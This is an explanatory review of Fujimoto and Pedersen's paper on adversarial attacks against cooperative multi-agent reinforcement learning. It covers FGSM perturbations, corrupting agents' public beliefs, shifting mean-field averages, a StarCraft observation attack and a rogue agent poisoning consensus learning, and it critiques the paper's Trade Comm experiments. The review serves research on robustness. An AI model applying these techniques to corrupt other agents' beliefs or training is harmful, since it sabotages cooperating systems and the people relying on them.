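# "Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI" by Ted Fujimoto and Arthur Paul Pedersen

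## Cooperative AI and adversarial machine learning before the paper

"Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI" is a short machine-learning paper by Ted Fujimoto of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and Arthur Paul Pedersen of the City College of New York. They posted three drafts to the preprint server arXiv between November 2021 and March 2022. The paper is about artificial agents that learn to cooperate with each other or with people. Fujimoto and Pedersen argue that the methods that make these agents good at cooperating also give attackers new targets. They describe three weak points and test one by slightly changing the agents' beliefs in a small trading game and measuring how much worse the agents do.

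Fujimoto had already studied attacks on reinforcement learning agents. In *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021) built an agent whose only aim is to lower its victim's expected total reward. They found that someone looking for weaknesses in a well-trained agent does not need access to the game's rewards. Pedersen's background is in decision theory and probability. According to the CUNY CREST Institute's *Meet Dr. Arthur Paul Pedersen*, Pedersen earned a Carnegie Mellon doctorate for work in probability and statistics and has studied how individuals and groups decide when information is incomplete or contradictory.

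### Learning by reward, alone and in company

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program, which the field calls an agent, receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that takes it from observation to action. That rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

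$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is this expected sum, counted from that situation onward.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. To each agent, the others are part of that environment, so it keeps changing as they learn. Each agent also usually observes only part of it. A common remedy is to let the agents pool their information during training and act separately afterwards.

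Much depends on how the agents' rewards relate. Agents that share one reward form a team. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Most situations lie between these two, and researchers call them mixed-motive.

### The cooperative AI programme

The famous results of the 2010s came mostly from zero-sum games such as go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues thought this focus lopsided in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Among citations to multi-agent papers, they found that around 10–15% in machine learning and reinforcement learning went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Yet pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding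 a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to team up.

So they proposed the field of cooperative AI, defined as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field takes the agents' preferences as given. Alignment research, which they treat as a related field, studies whether a machine's goals match what its owner intends.

They organise the field around four capabilities and use small games to show what each is for.

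- **Understanding.** Two researchers each choose a topic, C or D. The second prefers C whatever happens. The first likes both topics equally, provided they work together. If the first knows the second's preference, both choose C and each gets a payoff of 1. If not, the first may guess D and get 0.
- **Communication.** In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a lone stag hunter gets −1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Both can know all this and still settle for hare, because hare is safe. Announcing "stag" helps, since a hunter whose partner believes the announcement has every reason to follow through.
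- **Commitment.** In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Talk is useless here, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates would solve it.
- **Institutions.** These are the norms, contracts, reputation systems and formal rules that change the game or make promises stick.

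A self-driving car needs all of this. It has to judge whether a pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed it. It also has to assure a driver in the next lane that it will keep moving, or that driver won't make room.

Understanding matters most for Fujimoto and Pedersen. Dafoe and colleagues count an agent's beliefs about other agents' beliefs as part of understanding, and those may include beliefs about the first agent's own beliefs. In a trained system, such beliefs are numbers inside a program, and someone might alter them.

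Dafoe and colleagues discussed how cooperative skills could cause harm. Agents that cooperate well can harm outsiders, as when bidders collude in an auction. The same skills can also be used for deception and coercion. An agent that has learned to make its messages look honest can lie better, and a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Cooperation and coercion are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on the possibility of punishment, as in a legal contract. Their working hypothesis was that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do good on balance, because gains in coercive skill would tend to cancel out when everyone has them, while gains in cooperation would add up.

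That argument assumes that the skills work as trained. The dangers it lists are exclusion, collusion and coercion, which are all things that competent agents do to others. The list does not include an outsider corrupting a competent agent's inputs or beliefs. The closest remark to this is that knowing a target's weaknesses helps in coercing it.

The omission seems to have been typical of the field. The second workshop on cooperative AI took place in December 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its call for papers, reproduced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), lists trust, reputation, negotiation, market design and many other topics. It has no heading for attacks or security, though the organisers said the list was not exhaustive.

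### Adversarial examples

Research on attacking neural networks was by then a large field of its own, and it had grown up mainly around image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

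$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss, which measures the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for each number in the input. To increase the error, the attacker raises each number whose entry is positive and lowers each number whose entry is negative, all by the same small amount, the perturbation size $\varepsilon$.

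Small shifts to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying 100 inputs by 100 weights and adding the results. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Each shifted input moves the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but the attacker chooses the directions of the shifts so that all 100 effects add up, moving the score by 0.5. If the model outputs "yes" for scores above zero and the original score was 0.3, the attacker can lower it to −0.2 and change the answer to "no".

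Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.05, because most of the effects cancel when the signs are random. The attack also has less effect on models with fewer inputs. It moves the score by 50 when there are 10,000 inputs, but by only 0.05 when there are 10.

In an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record, changed an image classifier's answer. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, a stronger type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Adversarial training, a defence that mixes such images into the training data, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it between 86% and 91%.

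They explained this by saying that neural networks behave too much like the linear score above. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation would predict. The worked example is still useful for showing how a large number of small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

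FGSM uses the model's gradient, which an attacker needs the model's parameters to compute. An attack with access to those parameters is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker lacks that access and has to either query the model and observe its behavior, or build a replica and find inputs that fool it, since these often fool the original too. In *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021) moved closer to the black-box setting and asked how much an attacker can achieve by learning from the victim's actions alone.

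Attacks also differ in timing. A training-time attack happens while the agents are learning and changes what they learn. A test-time attack happens after training, when the policies are fixed, and manipulates the inputs they receive. Training-time attacks are especially worrying for agents that learn from one another, because one bad participant can shape what all the others learn.

### What researchers already knew about attacking teams

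Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, described their work as the first to study attacks on cooperating learners. Earlier researchers had attacked single reinforcement-learning agents with FGSM and defeated agents in competitive games by controlling their opponents. Lin and colleagues suspected that cooperation makes a team more fragile because the team comes to depend on each member.

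They tested this on a five-unit team in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the attacker could alter only what one unit observed. The attacker first used reinforcement learning to train a policy that found the actions by which that unit would hurt its team most. This step needed only black-box access. The attacker then computed changes to the unit's observations that would make it choose those actions. In their version, this second step was a white-box attack at test time. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. The attacked unit would walk away and hide until its team was nearly beaten, then wander towards the enemy and get killed.

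Most of the drop to zero came from losing one useful member out of five. When Lin and colleagues made the same unit act at random, the team won 3.4% of its games, so choosing bad actions deliberately added only the last few points. The experiment does show that an attacker can cause the whole drop by changing the unit's observations, without controlling the unit directly. This took some effort because each observation had only 96 numbers, far fewer than an image. Plain FGSM left the team winning 28.7% of its games, so Lin and colleagues designed a method that picks out pairs of inputs to change.

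Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied an attack made during training by a member of the group. In the learning method they examined, each agent has a private reward, and the goal is to maximise the agents' average reward. Each agent keeps a running estimate of that average and of the value of situations. It sends the parameters of these estimates to its neighbours and replaces its own parameters with a weighted average of those it receives. Over time the estimates agree, and each agent uses them to improve its policy.

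The attacker joins as an ordinary member, learns from its own reward, and sends out its parameters like everyone else, but doesn't average the others' parameters into its own. A toy example shows how this is enough to pull the other agents to the attacker's position. Four honest agents start with the number 0, the attacker stays at 1, and in each round every honest agent replaces its number with the plain average of all five. The honest agents hold 0.2 after one round, 0.36 after two, and 0.488 after three. Their gap to the attacker's number shrinks by a fifth each round, so after twenty rounds they hold about 0.99.

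Figura and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the learning method itself. With one such attacker, every agent's estimates converge to those for the attacker's reward alone, so the whole network ends up maximising that reward. The proof assumes exactly one attacker and estimates that are linear in their parameters. Their simulation used neural networks, which the proof does not cover, but the outcome was similar. Five agents on a six-by-six grid each had a target square to reach. All five learned to reach their targets without an attacker, but when one agent was an attacker, only it succeeded, because the other four were learning from an estimate in which their own targets had no weight.

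Fujimoto and Pedersen count fewer than half a dozen studies of this kind, against more than 6,000 papers on adversarial examples. The smaller count depends on which studies are included. The third draft's reference list omits the work of Lin and colleagues, and at least two papers from 2021 are also related. *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* presents both an attack and a defence for agents that pool their policies, and *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* addresses the defence of consensus learning. A broader count might exceed half a dozen, but it would still be far short of the thousands of papers on adversarial examples.

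They also saw a gap in the kinds of attack that had been studied. The StarCraft attack manipulated a single agent's observations, much as an attack on a lone agent would, and the consensus attack exploited an averaging rule. Neither involved an agent that keeps an explicit estimate of what the others believe or one that learns to influence how they behave. Cooperative AI researchers were now setting out to build agents with these abilities.

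## The argument: three ways to attack learned cooperation

### Obfuscation

Dafoe and colleagues named exclusion, collusion and coercion as the dangers of cooperative skill. The third draft of Fujimoto and Pedersen's *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) adds obfuscation, which is behaviour that undermines cooperation while hiding that it does so. Their example is a mediator who prolongs a dispute to profit from it. They consider self-driving vehicles, AI-regulated markets and human-machine teams vulnerable.

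Obfuscation overlaps with the older list, since Dafoe and colleagues already cited deception as a coercive skill. But a coercer wants to extract something from the target, whereas the mediator only needs the talks to drag on without anyone finding out why. The example also weakens Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion that trusted mediators, like reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations, might help honest agents more than deceptive ones.

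The mediator is a dishonest participant who acts through ordinary moves. A flat fee or a public record of how long past disputes took might solve the problem. In the attacks that Fujimoto and Pedersen go on to describe, an outsider instead alters data inside honest agents. Better incentives don't help against that, so the designer has to keep the intruder out or build agents that tolerate bad data.

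In practice the two threats can produce similar results. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), simulated robots in zero-sum games learned to win by moving in ways that confused their opponents, without becoming strong players. The attack stopped working when the victim could not see the attacker's position. So a participant can corrupt another agent's inputs without breaking into any system. In the StarCraft attack of Lin and colleagues, the reverse happened, and an outsider made a cooperative unit act like a saboteur.

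Fujimoto and Pedersen chose three methods as targets, each based on an idea about social life: reasoning about what others believe, treating a crowd as an average, and deciding over time whether to cooperate.

### Changing what agents believe

The belief attack targets a technique that Foerster, Song and colleagues developed for Hanabi in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. A hint conveys its literal content, such as which cards are red, but the player's choice of that hint over the others also carries information. To use this information, a player has to consider what the partner knew, what the partner thinks the player knows, and so on. Working out these nested beliefs often takes too much computation.

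Their solution is the public belief, which is the probability of each possible arrangement of private information, given only what everyone has seen:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = P\left(f^{\text{pri}}_t \mid f^{\text{pub}}_0, \dots, f^{\text{pub}}_t\right)$$

Here $f^{\text{pri}}$ stands for the private facts and $f^{\text{pub}}$ for the public ones. All agents run the same algorithm on the same public information, so each independently arrives at the same belief.

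An agent that acted on the public belief alone would ignore its own cards. The method therefore uses the belief to choose a table that lists an action for every private observation the acting agent might have. Everyone knows the table, but only the acting agent knows which row applies. When it acts, the others work backwards:

$$P(f^a \mid u^a, \mathcal{B}, \hat\pi) \;\propto\; \mathbb{1}\left[\hat\pi(f^a) = u^a\right] \, P(f^a \mid \mathcal{B})$$

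Here $\hat\pi$ is the table, $f^a$ is the agent's private information and $u^a$ is its action. The bracketed term equals 1 if the table prescribes that action for that private information, and 0 otherwise. So the observers drop every possibility that doesn't fit the action and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a partner holds item A or item B with equal probability, so the belief is (½, ½). The table prescribes "red" for A and "blue" for B. When the partner sends "red", item A keeps its weight of ½, item B drops to 0, and after rescaling the belief is (1, 0). If the table had prescribed "red" for both items, the message would have revealed nothing about the item, and the belief would have stayed at (½, ½).

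With this kind of inference, the method averaged 24.174 points in two-player Hanabi, about 9 more than earlier learning agents. Foerster and colleagues found that its beliefs were 40% less uncertain than beliefs based only on the literal content of hints.

Fujimoto and Pedersen point out that the agents' beliefs also need protection. Even if nobody can tamper with the agents' observations, an attacker may still change the beliefs computed from them. That is correct, but the harm depends on when the attacker acts and what the partner's message rules out. If the attacker changes (½, ½) to (0.9, 0.1) before the message and the table stays the same, the message "blue" still updates the belief to (0, 1), because it rules out item A. The tampering does lasting damage if it comes after the message, or if the message leaves several possibilities open, since the false ratio between those survives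 the update.

The design of Foerster and colleagues also makes the table a weak point, though Fujimoto and Pedersen do not discuss this. Each agent derives the table from the public belief, using a random seed that the agents shared beforehand. If an attacker changes one agent's copy of the belief, that agent's table may differ from its partner's. If the two rows were swapped, for example, "red" would lead the agent to (0, 1), and it would be certain of the wrong item. An ordinary input error can make an agent act badly, but this error would also make it misread messages that arrive intact.

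The third draft describes this as a white-box attack, but to change a stored belief, the attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory while the agent runs, not just read the model's parameters. Someone with that access could usually just change the agent's action. The change is also easy to detect, at least in small games, because anyone with the public record can recompute the public belief and compare it with the stored one. The threat is more realistic if one server computes the belief and sends it to all the agents, because an attacker could intercept it on the way.

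### Shifting the average

When many agents learn together, keeping track of each one becomes impractical. With 10 actions each, 100 agents have $10^{100}$ possible joint actions. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the neighbours' separate actions with their average. If three of an agent's four neighbours choose "down" and one chooses "up", the mean action is 75% down and 25% up. The agent learns how good its own actions are against that mix. This approximation loses little if the agents are alike, because their deviations from the average sum to zero and only smaller, second-order effects remain.

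In one of their tasks, agents each choose a number from 0 to 9, like traffic controllers deciding how many vehicles to send onto a main road, and the group's score depends on the total. Every method they tried did well with 100 agents, but only the mean-field methods learned with 500 and 1,000.

*Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona, Laurière and Tan, 2019) studied a related approach in which each agent uses its own state and the average state of all agents. Fujimoto and Pedersen describe an attack on such an average, in which the attacker slightly changes what many agents observe, perhaps with the fast gradient sign method. Each change is too small for anyone to notice, but Fujimoto and Pedersen argue that in large groups "the many small attacks can add up".

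In an average, they don't. If the attacker changes $n$ of $N$ observations by at most $\varepsilon$ each, the mean moves by at most

$$\frac{n}{N}\,\varepsilon$$

which never exceeds $\varepsilon$. Take 100 agents and a shift of 0.01. Shifting one agent moves the mean by 0.0001. Shifting all of them in random directions typically moves it by about 0.001, since most of the shifts cancel. If all the shifts point the same way, the mean moves by 0.01, exactly as much as each single observation. The phrase about adding up recalls the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, but that argument was about a sum, and an average divides the total by the number of inputs.

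A better version of the argument assumes that each agent's observation already contains random error of about 0.1. A shift of 0.01 in one observation is too small to notice against that error. But the errors of 100 agents largely cancel in the mean, leaving an error of about 0.01, so a shift of 0.01 applied to every agent is as large as the error. With 10,000 agents, the error in the mean falls to 0.001, and the shift is ten times larger. A policy that has learned to rely on a precise average may react to it. The errors cancel like this only if they are independent between agents. Carmona and colleagues distinguish such errors from common shocks, which, like a coordinated attack, hit every agent at once and do not average out.

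The same calculation helps the defender, who can look for the shift in the mean instead of in individual observations. Fujimoto and Pedersen say the danger depends on nobody checking the mean.

Small changes can still add up in what the agents do next. In the traffic task, Yang and colleagues score a total of $x$ vehicles as

$$G(x) = x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}$$

The score peaks at 423, when the total is about 445 vehicles. If one of 100 controllers sends two extra vehicles, the score hardly changes. If a false average leads all of them to send two extra, the total rises to 645 and the score falls to 144. The attacker needs only a modest effect on each controller, because they all respond to the same wrong number.

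Fujimoto and Pedersen's other mean-field attack targets the mean action. They assume that a cooperating group settles into predictable behaviour, so an attacker would push the reported mix of actions towards uniform, with a little more weight on the worse ones. A toy example from Yang and colleagues shows when this might work. An agent with four neighbours earns −2 if none of them faces the same way as it does, and one point more for each that does. If all four choose "down", "down" earns 2 and "up" earns −2. If the attacker makes it look as though one neighbour has switched, the apparent rewards become 1 and −1, and "down" is still clearly better. The agent loses its reason to prefer either action only when its neighbours appear to be split two against two. Smaller changes could still matter during training, when agents choose partly at random and a narrower gap makes mistakes more likely.

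But a uniform mix isn't always a sign of failure. If half the drivers always take the northern bridge and half always take the southern one, the mean action is uniform even though every driver is predictable. This may be the best way to share the bridges. An attacker who wanted to cause a jam would push the mix away from uniform.

### Making a partner look like a defector

Fujimoto and Pedersen call their remaining attack perhaps the most representative of what it means to subvert cooperation. It starts from four payoffs in a two-player game. $R$ is the reward that each player gets if both cooperate, and $P$ is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff $T$ and the cooperator the sucker's payoff $S$. The game is a social dilemma if

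- $R > P$, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- $R > S$, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone;
- $2R > T + S$, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- $T > R$ or $P > S$, so a player has a reason to defect out of greed or out of fear.

In a stag hunt with $R=4$, $T=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, fear is the only motive to defect. Let $p$ be the probability that a player assigns to the partner cooperating. The player's expected payoff is $4p$ from cooperating and $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ from defecting, so cooperating is better only if $p$ is above ½. At $p = 0.6$, cooperating yields 2.4 and defecting 2.2, so the player cooperates. If an attacker lowers $p$ to 0.4, cooperating yields 1.6 and defecting 1.8, so the player defects. The partner, who was cooperating, gets 0 instead of 4. If the partner then expects defection next time, both will defect, making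 the false impression true.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with $R=3$, $T=4$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, by contrast, defecting gives a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating at any value of $p$, so players have no incentive to cooperate even without a false belief.

Beliefs matter again when the game is repeated. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. If both players follow it, a single false report of defection causes a real defection in the next round. The partner defects in the round after that, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2 per round instead of 3.

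Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the inequalities to games that last many steps, where no single move counts as cooperating or defecting. In their Gathering game, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a while, and the other then has the apples to itself. Here cooperation and defection are properties of a whole policy. To find the payoffs, the researchers sort trained policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, let them play each other, and record the expected total reward from a starting state $s$. For example,

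$$R(s) = V^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s), \qquad T(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s)$$

where $V$ is the value of the game to a player, and $\pi^C$ and $\pi^D$ are a cooperative and a defecting policy. If the four payoffs satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues sort the policies by what they call a social behaviour metric. In Gathering, this is how often a player fires the beam. They classify policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting.

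Fujimoto and Pedersen write that choosing a cooperative or defecting policy depends on this metric, and that an adversary could use it to trick agents into defecting more often. But the agents in the 2017 study never use the metric. Each has a single network that learns which actions bring it reward, rather than separate cooperative and defecting policies to choose between. Only the researchers use the metric, to assign labels, so tampering with it would corrupt those labels without changing the agents' behaviour.

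The attack as they describe it therefore has no target in that system. By 2019, though, some learning agents measured how nice their partners had been and earned reward for matching it, and that measure would be a weak point. Even the simpler agents can be attacked through their experience. Leibo and colleagues found that policies became more aggressive when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. An attacker who made apples look scarce during training might also make the policies more aggressive.

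Fujimoto and Pedersen also sketch an idealised attacker for this setting. It is itself a learning agent with white-box access, and it makes small, bounded changes to the victim's policy. It earns a reward whenever the victim fails to cooperate by the end of an episode. The metric is useful here for determining when the attacker earns that reward. But a victim can fail to cooperate without defecting, since some policies fall between the two thresholds. The attacker could therefore earn its reward by making the victim wander about uselessly, like the StarCraft unit.

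Damage does not always favour defection either. In Wolfpack, the other game in the 2017 study, two wolves earn more if they are close together when they catch their prey. Cooperating takes more coordination than hunting alone, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. In Gathering, defecting takes more skill because the agent has to aim its beam, and agents with larger networks defected more. Crude interference might therefore reduce cooperation in Wolfpack but also reduce defection in Gathering.

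### Unique or analogous?

Fujimoto and Pedersen call these vulnerabilities "unique to cooperative AI" in the abstracts of the first two drafts. In the third draft's abstract, they call them analogous to known vulnerabilities, though they keep the word "unique" in a later section.

"Analogous" fits better because none of the three targets belongs only to cooperative systems. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), the source of the learning algorithm in Fujimoto and Pedersen's experiments, states that better ways of handling public beliefs are important for two-player zero-sum games too. Yang and colleagues set up mean-field learning as a non-cooperative game, and one of their tests is a battle between two armies of 64. Leibo and colleagues study self-interested agents. The attack methods are also familiar. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017)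 had already reported that small changes to the input harm trained policies in four Atari games, with or without white-box access.

Attacks on agents that rely on one another can spread harm in ways that single-agent attacks cannot. If an attacker deceives a lone Atari player, that player loses points. In the stag hunt, the partner who wasn't attacked loses the most, and that partner's sensible reaction then makes things worse. An altered public belief can make two agents decode the same message differently. These effects require several agents that rely on one another, which is common in cooperative AI but also occurs among rivals who only need to coordinate on a few things.

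## The experiments in three drafts, November 2021 to March 2022

Fujimoto and Pedersen tested only one of the three weak points they identified, the public belief. They used a game called Trade Comm, which has a known perfect score and is small enough for a computer to track the belief exactly. Both the game and the learning method come from *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*.

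### The trading game

Trade Comm has two players who share one reward. In the third draft's version there are 12 items and 12 words, and a game goes like this:

1. Each player gets one random item from its own pile and sees only that item.
2. Player 1 sends one of the 12 words to player 2.
3. Player 2 sends one of the 12 words back.
4. Both players request a trade at the same moment, each naming the item to give and the item to receive.

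If player 1 asks to swap its item for player 2's, and player 2 asks for the same swap, both get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

The words mean nothing at first, so the players have to develop a code. There are 144 possible deals. If every item has its own word, player 1's message leaves 12 deals possible and player 2's reply leaves one. The trade then always succeeds.

Players who know only their own item and guess the other's independently are each right 1 time in 12, so the trade succeeds 1 time in 144. (They can do better without talking if both always assume that the partner holds the same item. That works whenever it's true, 1 time in 12.)

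The hard part is finding a good code. There are $12^{12}$ ways to assign a word to each item, almost nine trillion, and only about 1 in 18,600 of them gives every item its own word. If player 1 uses the same word for just two items, player 2 can't tell them apart and will ask for the wrong one half the time. Even if everything else goes perfectly, 12 of the 144 deals fail and the average reward is 0.917.

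### How the agents learn

The learning method, Cooperative Approximate Policy Iteration (CAPI), treats the two players as if a coordinator were directing them. The coordinator sees only public information, which here means the words sent so far, and holds the public belief about both items. Because it doesn't know which item player 1 has, it picks a prescription, a table with an action for each possible item, such as "send word 7 if you have item 3". Foerster and colleagues use the same kind of table. The agents don't need a real coordinator when they play, because each can run an identical copy of it.

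At each decision CAPI feeds the public belief $b$ to a neural network, which suggests a large number of candidate prescriptions. It then gives each candidate $\Gamma$ a score:

$$q(\Gamma) = r(b,\Gamma) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,\Gamma)\, V(b_o)$$

Here $r$ is the expected immediate reward, $o$ is a public observation that might follow, such as a word, and $b_o$ is the belief after that observation. $V$ is the network's estimate of the reward the players can expect from then on. CAPI usually plays the highest-scoring candidate but sometimes plays a random one to explore. It trains the network to suggest the highest-scoring prescription more often and to predict its score.

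For player 1's first message, a table with a different word for each item leads to 12 possible beliefs, each with probability 1/12. In each of them player 2 knows player 1's item, so a well-trained network gives each a value of 1 and the table scores 1. If the table uses the same word for every item, player 2 has to guess, and the table scores at most 1/12. If someone corrupts the beliefs that the network takes as input, its value estimates may be wrong. CAPI may then select the worse table and train the network to suggest it again.

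In each "episode", CAPI plays out every branch that could occur under the chosen prescriptions, so 1,000 episodes cover far more than 1,000 deals. When CAPI's developers ran it on the 12-item game without interference, it found a perfect solution within 2,000 episodes in 30 of 32 runs. They note that it does not scale to Hanabi.

### From random noise to a chosen attack

In the first two drafts, Fujimoto and Pedersen used a smaller game with 5 items and 5 words. During training they added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero) to the agents' beliefs, with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 0.5, 1 or 2. They used five random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a run's random choices.

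Pairs without noise converged on the best solution after about 400 episodes. Most pairs with noise of 0.5 also reached it, but pairs with noise of 1 or 2 did not.

The third draft has 12 items and 12 words, and replaces the noise with a white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method. The perturbation size ε was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, again with five seeds. Without an attack, training converged after about 1,000 episodes. Under attack, the agents did worse at every value of ε.

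| | First and second drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 November and 6 December 2021 | March 2022 |
| Items and words | 5 of each | 12 of each |
| Success by independent guessing | 1 in 25 | 1 in 144 |
| Change to beliefs in training | Gaussian noise | White-box FGSM |
| Sizes | Standard deviation 0.5, 1, 2 | ε = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Without the change | Converged after about 400 episodes | Converged after about 1,000 episodes |
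| With the change | Most reached the optimum at 0.5, but not at 1 or 2 | Worse at every size |

In the third draft, Fujimoto and Pedersen call a result optimal if the expected reward is at least 0.99. If the agents follow fixed tables, their expected reward is the number of successful deals divided by 144. One failed deal gives 0.993 and two give 0.986, so this strict threshold allows at most one failure.

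The attacks at 0.5 and 0.7 look alike by this measure, but it records only whether agents clear the threshold, not how far they fall short. A pair that scores 0.917 because of one ambiguous word counts the same as a pair that never developed a code. One attack could therefore have done much more damage than the other and still left the same number of optimal results.

### Was it the attack or just the disturbance?

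The abstract of the second draft calls the changes "simple, adversarial perturbations". They are simple, but Gaussian noise is not adversarial in the usual sense, because nobody chooses its direction to do harm. The first experiment therefore shows that CAPI learns badly from very noisy beliefs, which is unsurprising.

An example shows how noisy they were. If the public record has already settled which of five items a partner holds, the belief is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). After noise is added to each number, the item with the highest number is the right one about 79% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 49% if it is 1, and 33% if it is 2. A blind guess would be right 20% of the time.

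The third draft's switch to FGSM fixes the problem of direction, but it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the direction of the shifts and how much from their size alone. A control would shift every number by the same ε, choosing up or down at random for each. If the agents did about as badly as under FGSM, the attacker's knowledge of the network would have added little. The third draft reports no such control. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, lists random noise of the correct size among its checks and warns against relying on FGSM alone.

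Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, had compared random noise with FGSM for a single agent playing the Atari game Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent's performance, though noise of up to 0.05 seriously damaged it. FGSM succeeded with an ε between 0.001 and 0.005, so the direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal in Pong. It might matter less in Trade Comm, because much of FGSM's strength comes from adding up many small effects, and the belief has far fewer numbers than the 1,764 pixels of their Pong images.

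Comparing the drafts can't replace the missing control, because Fujimoto and Pedersen also moved from 5 items to 12 between drafts, and the larger game is much harder. With 5 items there are only 3,125 ways to assign the words, and about 1 in 26 gives every item its own word. Most agents coped with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 but did worse under an FGSM shift of 0.5, which is similar in size. The harder game may explain that difference, so it isn't clear evidence that the direction of the shift mattered.

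### How large the changes were

Adversarial examples are worrying because the changes are tiny, but the changes in these experiments were large. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a shift of 0.3 covers almost a third of the range. For example (this calculation is not from the drafts), an agent that is certain its partner holds the first of two items has the belief (1, 0). An attack with ε = 0.3 can change this to (0.7, 0.3), which still favours the right item. With ε = 0.7, it can become (0.3, 0.7), which favours the wrong one.

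An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 can set both to 0.5 and erase the belief. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes the same point about images, where a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can be expected to beat random guessing. Two of the three attacks in the third draft are at or above this level, so they give little evidence about whether a subtle change to a belief would hurt. Tests at 0.01 or 0.05 would have been more informative.

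A larger ε need not be worse for the agents, though. Because Trade Comm's items all start out equally likely and CAPI's tables are fixed, a belief only specifies which items are still possible, and the original CAPI feeds its network these beliefs as 0s and 1s. Under FGSM at 0.7, a 0 becomes −0.7 or 0.7, and a 1 becomes 0.3 or 1.7. These four values are distinct, so a network that trains under this attack could in principle learn that 0.7 means 0 and 0.3 means 1. At 0.5, a 0 and a 1 can both become 0.5, so the network can't always tell them apart. This could be another reason 0.7 did not look worse than 0.5, if the attack worked on the beliefs in this form.

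Fujimoto and Pedersen do not say in the drafts whether they restored the perturbed beliefs to valid probabilities. FGSM can turn (1, 0) into (1.3, 0.3), but no probability can exceed 1. Gaussian noise will nearly always produce numbers that don't add up to 1. If nobody corrected these numbers, a one-line check would expose the tampering. If the numbers should all be 0 or 1, rounding each to the nearer value would completely undo the smallest attack, a shift of 0.3.

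### Training under attack

In the introduction, Fujimoto and Pedersen warn about test-time attacks, but in their experiments they attack agents that are still learning. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, which they cite as a model, attacked policies that had finished training.

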